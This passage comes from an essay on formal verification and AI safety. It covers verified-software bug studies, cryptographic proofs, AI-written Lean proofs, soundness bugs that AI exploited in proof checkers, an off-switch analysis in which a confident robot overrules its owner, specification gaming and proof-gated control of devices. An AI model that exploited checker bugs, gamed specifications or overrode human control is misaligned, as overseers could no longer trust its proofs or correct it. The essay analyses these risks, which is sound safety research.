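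Without a proof, six weeks of failed attacks would be only modest evidence of security, since a better team might have succeeded. The proof gives a reason to expect the same result against other attackers, as long as their attacks fall within the model the proof assumes. It didn't require proving anything about the camera software. The same kind of isolation could therefore limit what an AI system can access, even if nobody understands how the system works. But an AI that controls a robot's arms must be able to send them commands, and isolation wouldn't stop it from sending bad ones.

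### Where testers found the bugs

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In a 2011 study, researchers tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle section, which rearranges programs to make them faster. The researchers found none in CompCert's middle section after about six years of processor time, according to a passage that seL4 quotes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) points out that they did find bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof.

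*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined a harder kind of software, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The study covered IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, dropped and duplicated network messages, and simulated disk errors.

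"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in or beneath the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. In more than eight months of looking, the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such mistakes are common in unverified systems of this kind.

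Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always deliver a complete request, and it crashed when only half had arrived. Chapar's algorithms needed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Another crash came from verified code, when a function in Verdi ran out of memory because one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function computed the right answer, but the theorem did not cover how much memory it needed.

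The specification bugs were harder to notice because nothing went wrong when the software ran. IronFleet's server discards repeated requests, so a client that resends "add one" after a lost reply doesn't add two. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of the property did not include discarding repeated requests.

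The worst of the tool bugs was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output, not in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning. The program stopped reading after the first message and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. It could then report any program as verified, including one that asserted a falsehood.

Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. That focus could partly explain why so many bugs turned up at the edges of the verified code, but it cannot explain the lack of protocol bugs, because the researchers searched for those deliberately.

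A larger proof can close some of the gaps. Chlipala considers a verified program that runs on a verified processor. If each proof uses its own description of the processor's instructions, a mistake in either description could go unnoticed. If engineers instead try to prove a single theorem about the program and processor together, a serious mistake will block the proof. The instruction set no longer appears in the final theorem, which concerns only the bytes that go in and out. But the proof still stops where the system exchanges those bytes with sensors, networks and people.

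### "Provable security" in cryptography

Cryptographers have spoken of provable security since the late 1970s, and MIRI treats their experience as a warning. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed an encryption scheme and proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring a large number. The scheme encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

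A small example shows the idea of the proof. Let n be 77, which is 7 × 11, and suppose that someone has a machine that can decrypt any message. They choose 9, whose square, 81, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, and ask the machine to decrypt 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 2, 9, 68 and 75. The machine receives only the 4, so its answer doesn't depend on which of the four numbers they started from, and half the time it will return 2 or 75. If it returns 2, they subtract it from 9 and get 7, a factor of 77. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Anyone who can decrypt messages can therefore factor n.

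The argument is valid, but it shows only that the scheme is secure if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out a second weakness. If an attacker can trick the owner of the secret key into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, the owner does what the machine does in the proof, and the attacker can use the proof's calculation to break the scheme.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system by sending it altered messages and studying the error messages it returned. Other attackers have measured a device's power consumption or the radiation it gives off. These attacks use information that the formal description of the attacker left out, so they can succeed without breaking the mathematics.

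Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme, OMS, with a security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof checker would have rejected that proof, but it would have accepted a correct formal version of Rabin's.

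An assumption can also fail after years of scrutiny. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer should be unable to forge, had survived two years of expert review. Its security rested on the assumed difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours with one researcher. Willison (2026) gives the cost as $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which would cut the work of attacking a key with 128 bits of strength from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

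### Proofs written by AI

For most of this period, the main objection to formal verification was the amount of work it took. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI had written its 13 million lines in 11 days. At the pace of the Kepler project, that many lines would have taken about 520 work-years.

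Line count overstates the achievement somewhat, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. Pruning cut one AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But even if nine-tenths of the Fermat proof were unnecessary, the gain in speed would be enormous.

In early 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, is that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had written more than three million lines of Lean proof covering the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal,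 down to individual machine instructions.

The largest effort of this kind appears to be the one Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

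The theorems are about security, a narrower aim than proving that each library does everything it should. Chlipala observes that a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, can give an attacker so much power that almost no theorem about the program would still hold. Proving even a modest theorem therefore tends to rule out the most common security holes.

AI can also redo some of the work that took the Sydney group years. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* presents a system that proves up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. The system had to find the proofs, but the seL4 team had already worked out which theorems to prove.

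The AI-written proofs have held up well so far, and the failures have occurred in familiar places. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to look for bugs. The agent ran the program on malformed input more than 105 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

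It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, about which no theorems had been proved. This code didn't check the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The other was in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. For the largest n that a 64-bit number can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far beyond them. This bug affected every version of Lean that existed at the time.

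### Flaws in the checkers

A false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, published by Ramana Kumar on 25 July, revealed one of the Lean kernel bugs of July 2026. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker called Nanoda accepted the disproof, and that Lean's list of the axioms behind it showed nothing unusual. Kumar had AI assistance, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready one hour after they received a report of the bug.

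Kumar's proof passed both checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. The Lean Language Reference explains that Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidents than against someone who looks for a weakness in each and combines what they find. De Moura, who created Lean, commented that "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the system used for the seL4 proofs.

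A false proof can also bypass the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts a piece of a text. For an extremely distant position, Lean's logic defined the result as an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The researchers combined the two results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. A careful reader could have caught the trick, because Lean's list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

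The developers have responded by verifying the checker itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes con-leche, a Lean proof checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone must still check con-leche's correctness proof, but they can examine that one proof closely instead of every proof that anyone submits. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

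### Whether the theorem is the right one

Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given, and that statement can easily be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it can exist.

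A machine-checked proof can also be correct but prove something other than the advertised result. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, it supplied Lean code for some of them. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

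Reading the statement is sometimes a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions the statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through.

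In mathematics, a completed proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions are correct when experts already believe the theorem, because a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. The evidence is weaker in software, because many mistakes in a specification omit or weaken requirements, which makes the specification easier to satisfy. For example, IronFleet's specification omitted repeated requests, and this did not hinder its proof.

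The labour of writing proofs was the main practical obstacle to using verification widely, and AI has removed much of it. This makes it realistic to verify the conventional software around an AI system, such as the kernel that isolates it or the filter that checks its commands. People must still check whether the theorem is the one they need and whether its assumptions are true.

Proofs that are easy to produce can also help a little with finding gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues suggested testing a specification by deliberately damaging the software and checking whether it still passes verification. On IronFleet, their tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 random attempts, depending on the function, to find a change that disabled the handling of repeated requests without causing the proof to fail. An AI that can repair proofs quickly could run such experiments on a much larger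 scale. They expose requirements that the programmers built into the software but left out of the specification, though not requirements that nobody thought of, because then there is nothing in the software to damage.

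## Defining trustworthy behaviour precisely enough to prove it

To prevent buffer overflows, a program must write only to memory it has reserved. Engineers can agree on this short rule even if they disagree about what the program is for. Nobody has such a rule for "trustworthy". Whether a household robot deserves a family's trust depends on what they want, what would hurt them and how the robot's actions turn out, none of which is in the robot's software.

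A proof cannot make up for a poor definition, and each repair to the definition rules out only a bad solution that someone has already thought of. Suppose the manufacturer of a childcare robot proves that the child never touches a hot stove while the robot is on duty. The robot could satisfy the theorem by locking the child in a bedroom. If the manufacturer adds that every door must stay unlocked, the robot could comply by never lighting the stove, even to cook dinner.

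### Security and harmlessness

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that the physical world is too messy for strong guarantees. One commenter, who otherwise favours formal proof, gave an example that involves only software.

Imagine a program that sends requests to database servers across the internet. Some of them run MySQL 5.1.32, an old version with a bug that nobody has discovered. Say that it scrambles its records if a client creates a table, renames it and deletes a row, all within one second. Each request is ordinary and permitted. The program's authors might want to prove two things about it:

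```
secure:    for every sequence of inputs, the program writes
           only to its own memory
harmless:  for every system the program can reach, that system
           still works as its owner wants after receiving
           the program's messages
```

The first statement mentions only the program, and the theorem covers every possible input, so the authors don't need to know who might attack it or why. To prove the second statement, which mentions every other system, they would need the code of each server, including the undiscovered bug, and they would need to know what each owner wants. A request to delete last year's invoices might arrive with a valid password, and a server with no bugs would delete them even if losing them ruined the owner.

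Testing won't settle the matter either. With 1,000 kinds of request, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five, and testing them all on a single version of the server would take about 32 years at a million sequences per second.

Developers could prove that their program never sends anything, but then it would be useless. A better solution is to prove that the server withstands every sequence of requests, so that nobody has to prove that a particular client won't trigger a bug in it. Omohundro suggested roughly this approach in the same discussion. The infrastructure would be secured and would refuse any request from an AI that doesn't come with a proof that the request obeys the rules. This is a good solution for databases, which engineers can replace, but it doesn't help with things that nobody can redesign.

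The human body is one of them. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark suggested building laboratory machines that provably will not make dangerous biological material. For a machine that synthesises DNA to order, the specification might be that it must never produce a sequence that harms anyone. This has the same form as the second statement above, with the server replaced by a body that biologists only partly understand. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a critic of such proposals, compares the missing knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The figure is rhetorical, and AI may shorten the wait, but biologists do lack the knowledge. The talk mentions, for example, RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles and has no known function.

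Even complete knowledge of biology would not define harm. A vaccine can give people a fever for a day, and most of them consider the protection worth it. The specification would have to include which changes to their bodies people want in order to separate harmful sequences from harmless ones.

### Forbidding particular things

One reply is that nobody needs to define goodness. In the scheme Tegmark describes in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a person writes a specification for a particular tool, and a powerful AI builds the tool and proves that the tool meets the specification. The specification can be a short list of prohibitions.

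The DNA machine could refuse any order that matches a list of known dangerous sequences. Engineers could prove that it always does so, but they must first decide what counts as a match. DNA has several spellings for most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so a typical protein of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁴⁰ spellings. A rule that compared the DNA letter by letter would miss nearly all of them. Comparing the resulting proteins avoids this problem and is just as easy to specify. However, two different proteins can have the same effect, and the list contains only known dangers. The proof would be well worth having, but it would show only that the machine makes nothing on the list, not that it makes nothing dangerous.

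The same compromise is available for the database program. Its developers can prove that it contacts only three named servers and sends each at most ten requests a minute. The proof is feasible because the rule concerns what the program sends. The rule limits the damage to those three servers, but the proof doesn't show that they are safe.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, describes a more flexible kind of rule, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. If a server fails on one day in 1,000 anyway, the rule might allow the system to raise the daily chance of failure from 0.1 per cent to 0.1001 per cent. Faults that the system didn't cause then don't count against it. Whoever writes the rule must still define a harmful outcome and predict how the server will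 respond. "Doing nothing" can also be unclear. For a robot halfway across a kitchen with a pan of hot oil, it might mean freezing, putting the pan down or letting go.

Prohibitions work best for machines that can do very little. The conveyor belt controller can only switch two motors on or off, so one rule excludes its only dangerous state. A general-purpose robot can act in so many ways that a short list of prohibitions will miss most of the harmful ones, and a more capable robot can find more of them.

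### Learning what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, proposes that engineers build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, rather than machines with fixed goals. The machines begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell calls such machines "provably beneficial". The theorems concern how a machine should act when it is unsure of people's preferences, so nobody has to write those preferences down.

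*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Russell and three colleagues, contains a simple theorem of this kind. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of old newspapers. It calculates a 60 per cent chance of pleasing the owner, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance of upsetting the owner, worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also ask the owner, who can either allow the action or switch the robot off. An owner who always decides correctly will stop the robot in the bad case, so the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 10 = 6, the highest of the three. The theorem shows more generally that if the owner is rational and there is no penalty for asking, asking is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or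 bad.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value of asking becomes:

```
0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 - 10e
```

This is greater than 2 only if e is below 0.4. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot should ask only if the owner is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure would therefore overrule an owner who errs 2 per cent of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. If the robot is certain of something false, the same calculation gives it no reason to leave the switch alone.

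The original theorem assumes that the owner knows what they want, understands what the action will do and chooses accordingly. The robot must also initially assign some probability to the truth if it is to benefit people in practice. These assumptions are plausible for old newspapers, but much less so when a very capable system proposes something its owner cannot understand.

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires further assumptions. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, and that the simplest combination need not be the right one. Someone who loses at chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Everyone assumes the first because of what they know about people in general, not because of the moves. Engineers who use this approach to avoid specifying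 what people want must therefore specify how people make mistakes, and watching more of the same behaviour cannot show whether they have done so correctly.

Large language models have absorbed much of this general knowledge and can judge most household situations sensibly. A manufacturer could use one as the specification, since a trained network is an exact mathematical function. The theorem would then be that the network rates everything the robot does as acceptable. Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces would have been this kind of specification, and Yudkowsky's objection to it still applies. A powerful planner might find actions that the network rates highly but people would hate.

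### Defining the goal indirectly

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for AI. Roughly, an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together into the people they wished to be. It should act where those wishes agree.

An indirect definition can be exact even if nobody knows the answer. For example, "the number of coins in the flat at noon tomorrow" refers to a definite number, although nobody has counted them. Similarly, the programmers would only have to describe a procedure that leads to the right values, without guessing those values or imposing the moral opinions of their own time on the future.

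In an IEET essay, Goertzel called the idea "incredibly infeasible". He argued that human values are fuzzy and constantly changing, and that people know them mainly through habit, empathy and memories of particular events, not as statements they could write down. He thought an AI would probably learn them best by interacting with people, which does not lend itself to guarantees. He had suggested an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that it wasn't neatly formalised either.

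Yudkowsky's proposal can accommodate shifting values, because it is about where the shifts would lead. But the procedure must give the same result whichever path a person's values take. Someone who reads Kant and then Bentham may end up with different convictions from someone who reads them in the opposite order. If so, the definition has to fix an order, and no order is obviously the right one. The fuzziness of values is a bigger problem, because the definition must also say which changes to a person count as improvements, and people disagree about that for the same reasons that they disagree about values.

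Combining the wishes of different people causes trouble even when each person's wishes are clear. Three flatmates are deciding what the robot should do first:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clean | cook | shop |
| Ben | cook | shop | clean |
| Cem | shop | clean | cook |

Two of the three prefer cleaning to cooking, two prefer cooking to shopping, and two prefer shopping to cleaning, so no option satisfies the rule "do what the majority prefers". Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI could leave such matters alone, but someone would have to decide how much agreement is enough for it to act. Ammann's plan treats combining preferences as an open research problem and also raises the question of how to make the result legitimate to the people it affects.

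Even with a flawless definition, the engineers would still have to prove that the robot's actions satisfy it. That would require working out what billions of people would conclude after long reflection, which nobody can do even approximately.

### Specifications written by AI

If people find specifications hard to write, AI might write them. Recent studies have tested AI on the easier part of the job, translating a requirement already stated in words into formal language.

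Small omissions are common. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for ordinary numbers, a set that is bounded and includes its boundary points) reaches a maximum. A natural translation into Lean omits the condition that the set is not empty. The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so the translated statement is false. In a pilot study, 19 per cent of a leading system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the FormalMATH project, which checked the meaning of grammatically valid Lean statements and rejected 60.7 per cent of them.

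Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers agreed with most of the rejections. One of the statements was that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

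Error messages from Lean helped the agent more with grammar than with meaning. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 valid statements, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. The number of valid but rejected statements rose from 9 to 76.

Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted 83 per cent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, against 21 per cent of the translations it made itself without tools. A closer review of the 54 it rejected found only 4 real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, AI seems to be rapidly overcoming the problem of mistranslating clear mathematical statements.

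Software raises a different difficulty, because the program itself may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Each model was given the requirement and the program and had to write a formal specification. A good specification should make a faulty program fail verification. Each model wrote a demonstrably faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. In 185 of 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification, and in 111 of these the specification had copied the program's behaviour instead of the requirement.

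One correct program, which counts the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, shows why copying code into a specification is easy. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that repeated this formula, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote a more informative specification that described how the diamond grows, but the verifier could not prove that this description matched the formula.

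The success rates will probably improve, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and stronger models now exist. Even with better models, a specification derived from a program can inherit the program's mistakes. If an AI that might not be trustworthy writes both the program and the specification, those mistakes may be deliberate.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), so no algorithm can translate every text correctly. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a system from translating nearly all real texts correctly. The paper also shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the written proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem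 still holds, but Lean has not confirmed the written argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how quickly a proof can be checked when the specification already exists. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof has about 17 million lines and no readable version, yet the Lean community certified it the next day. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and human experts check that library carefully. By contrast, Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks.

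In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton count specification among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. They have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. The Riemann case suggests that proofs need this process less than they think, but it supports their argument for statements and definitions. Nobody has a definition of trustworthy behaviour that experts have criticised and reused in this way. An AI could quickly translate a definition into Lean, but people would first have to agree on one.

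### What can still be proved

No one can yet prove that outcomes will be good or that an AI has a good goal, because no one has defined "good" precisely enough. A proof that the goal stays the same does not require that definition, since engineers can define "the same" by comparing two pieces of code, whatever the goal is.

Proofs about behaviour, checks on outputs and bounds on risk are still possible when people can state a requirement in measurable terms. For example, once a robot manufacturer has defined a collision, it can try to prove that its robot never causes one, that a filter blocks every command that would cause one, or that collisions stay below a stated rate.

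## Guarantees that hold relative to a model of the world

Whether a robot hits someone depends on its software, but also on the floor, the brakes and the people in the room. A proof that it will never hit anyone therefore needs a world model that covers these too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, treats the world model as a separate part of the safety argument, so that outsiders can inspect and dispute the model. The co-authors include Omohundro, Tegmark, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

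### A power grid example

In a guaranteed safe AI system, a verifier checks each proposed action against the world model and the specification, and issues a certificate that others can check. The AI can remain a black box because its proposals have no effect until they pass.

Suppose that a town draws its power from three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW). An AI manages the grid and wants to switch off one line for an hour so that a crew can repair it. The engineers have written:

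```
World model:    demand is at most 180 MW by day and 90 MW by night
                each line fails in a given hour with
                  probability at most 1 in 10,000
                the lines fail independently
                a blackout occurs only if demand exceeds the
                  capacity of the working lines
Specification:  the probability of a blackout during the
                  repair is at most 1 in 100,000
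```

The AI first proposes to do the work in the afternoon. The other two lines can carry 200 MW, but if either fails, only 100 MW remain for a town that may need 180. The probability of a blackout could be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 20 times the limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. The AI then proposes three in the morning, when a single line can supply the whole town. A blackout would then require both lines to fail, which has a probability of at most 1 in 100 million under the model, so the verifier accepts the plan. The certificate contains the calculation, which the operator can check without knowing how the AI came up with the plan.

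The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
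| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | randomised tests of stated properties |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | no model, because the rule must hold in every possible world | formal rules that AI writes and people audit | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
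| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | a search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The grid example has a level 3 model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another, and the weakness here is in the model. The two remaining lines might cross the same hillside, where one storm could bring down both. Records showing that each line fails once in 10,000 hours are compatible with the lines always failing together. If they do,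 then even with a verifier that made no mistake, the probability of a blackout during the night repair is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

Small chances that the model is wrong also add up, as errors do when an AI keeps rewriting itself. If an AI makes a decision every hour and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each time, the guarantee has a 99.8 per cent chance of holding for a day but only about a 42 per cent chance of holding for a year. A wrong model does not always lead to a blackout, so the real odds of avoiding one may be better. Still, the growing risk is a good reason to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again, as the paper suggests.

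### When nobody knows which model is right

The engineers could drop the assumption that the lines fail independently, but then the verifier would reject the night repair too. They could instead keep several models and let experience decide between them. Suppose they start with three theories about the lines, give each a weight of one third, and update the weights as records come in:

| Theory | Probability of a blackout during the night repair | Weight after some years |
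|---|---|---|
| The lines fail independently | 1 in 100 million | 88% |
| The lines share some minor causes of failure | 5 in a million | 10% |
| One storm can bring down both | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

The weighted average is about 2.5 in a million, which is below the limit. But if the storm theory is true, the real risk is 40 times the average.

In 2024 Bengio and several colleagues proposed a more cautious rule, which judges an action by the most alarming theory that is still plausible. The rule gives a bound because the true theory, if it is on the list, is unlikely to lose most of its weight. Its weight falls below a twentieth of the starting value only if the list as a whole gives the records more than 20 times the probability that the true theory gives them, and the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore keep every theory whose weight is at least a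 twentieth of the initial one third, or about 1.7 per cent, and be 95 per cent confident that they have kept the true one.

The storm theory, with a weight of 2 per cent, is still on the list, so the risk may be as high as 1 in 10,000 and the verifier rejects the repair. If further records reduce the theory's weight to 1 per cent, it drops off the list. The highest risk under any remaining theory is then 5 in a million, and the repair can go ahead.

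This improves on trusting a single model, but the bound holds only if the list includes the true theory or one close to it. If nobody thought to include sabotage, for example, the engineers will not discover it from records of storms. The confidence level is also too low, because a 5 per cent chance of having discarded the true theory is 5,000 times the limit in the specification. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, the engineers would have to keep every theory with a weight above about 3 in a million, and they would need far more data to rule out the alarming ones.

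For realistic problems, there are too many theories to calculate the weights exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests training neural networks to estimate them. The estimates should approach the correct weights with more training, but at any point they could still miss a theory that matters.

### Machines that demand a proof

A verifier protects the grid only if its decisions control the switches. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* proposes building the check into the equipment. The idea extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In that scheme, a program arrives with a proof that it follows certain safety rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

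In the 2023 proposal, physical devices would do the same. A switch on the grid would contain a specification and a small proof checker, and it would open only for a request that came with a valid proof that opening it was safe. The check would not depend on who sent the request or why. Checking a proof is easy even if finding it is very hard. The paper mentions a checker for nearly all of mathematics that is only 300 lines of code.

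Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. If every machine involved required a proof, the plot could fail at any stage. The processors would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesiser would reject the order, and the drones would not fly. Other rules would govern who may change a device's specification, perhaps by requiring a vote. A device that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys, so a thief could not use it to approve requests.

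The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently intelligent attacker may find it. However, the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the proof, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. The theorem also applies only to the system as the axioms describe it, so an attacker can defeat a proved system by using something the axioms leave out.

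### Rowhammer and the laws of physics

The Rowhammer attack changes a protected memory cell by rapidly rewriting its neighbours. A proof about the chip's digital logic doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out the small electric charge that stores each bit, which activity in nearby cells can disturb. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the hardware. They want to extend the proofs to the physics of the chip, which is level 4 on the scale for world models.

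That plan depends on knowing the relevant physics. In a 2024 discussion of Dickson's critique, Omohundro argued that physicists already know it. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who maintains that the Standard Model of particle physics, combined with general relativity, accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. The theory's known limits lie near black holes, in the early universe and at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, and the energies in a memory chip are also far below that limit.

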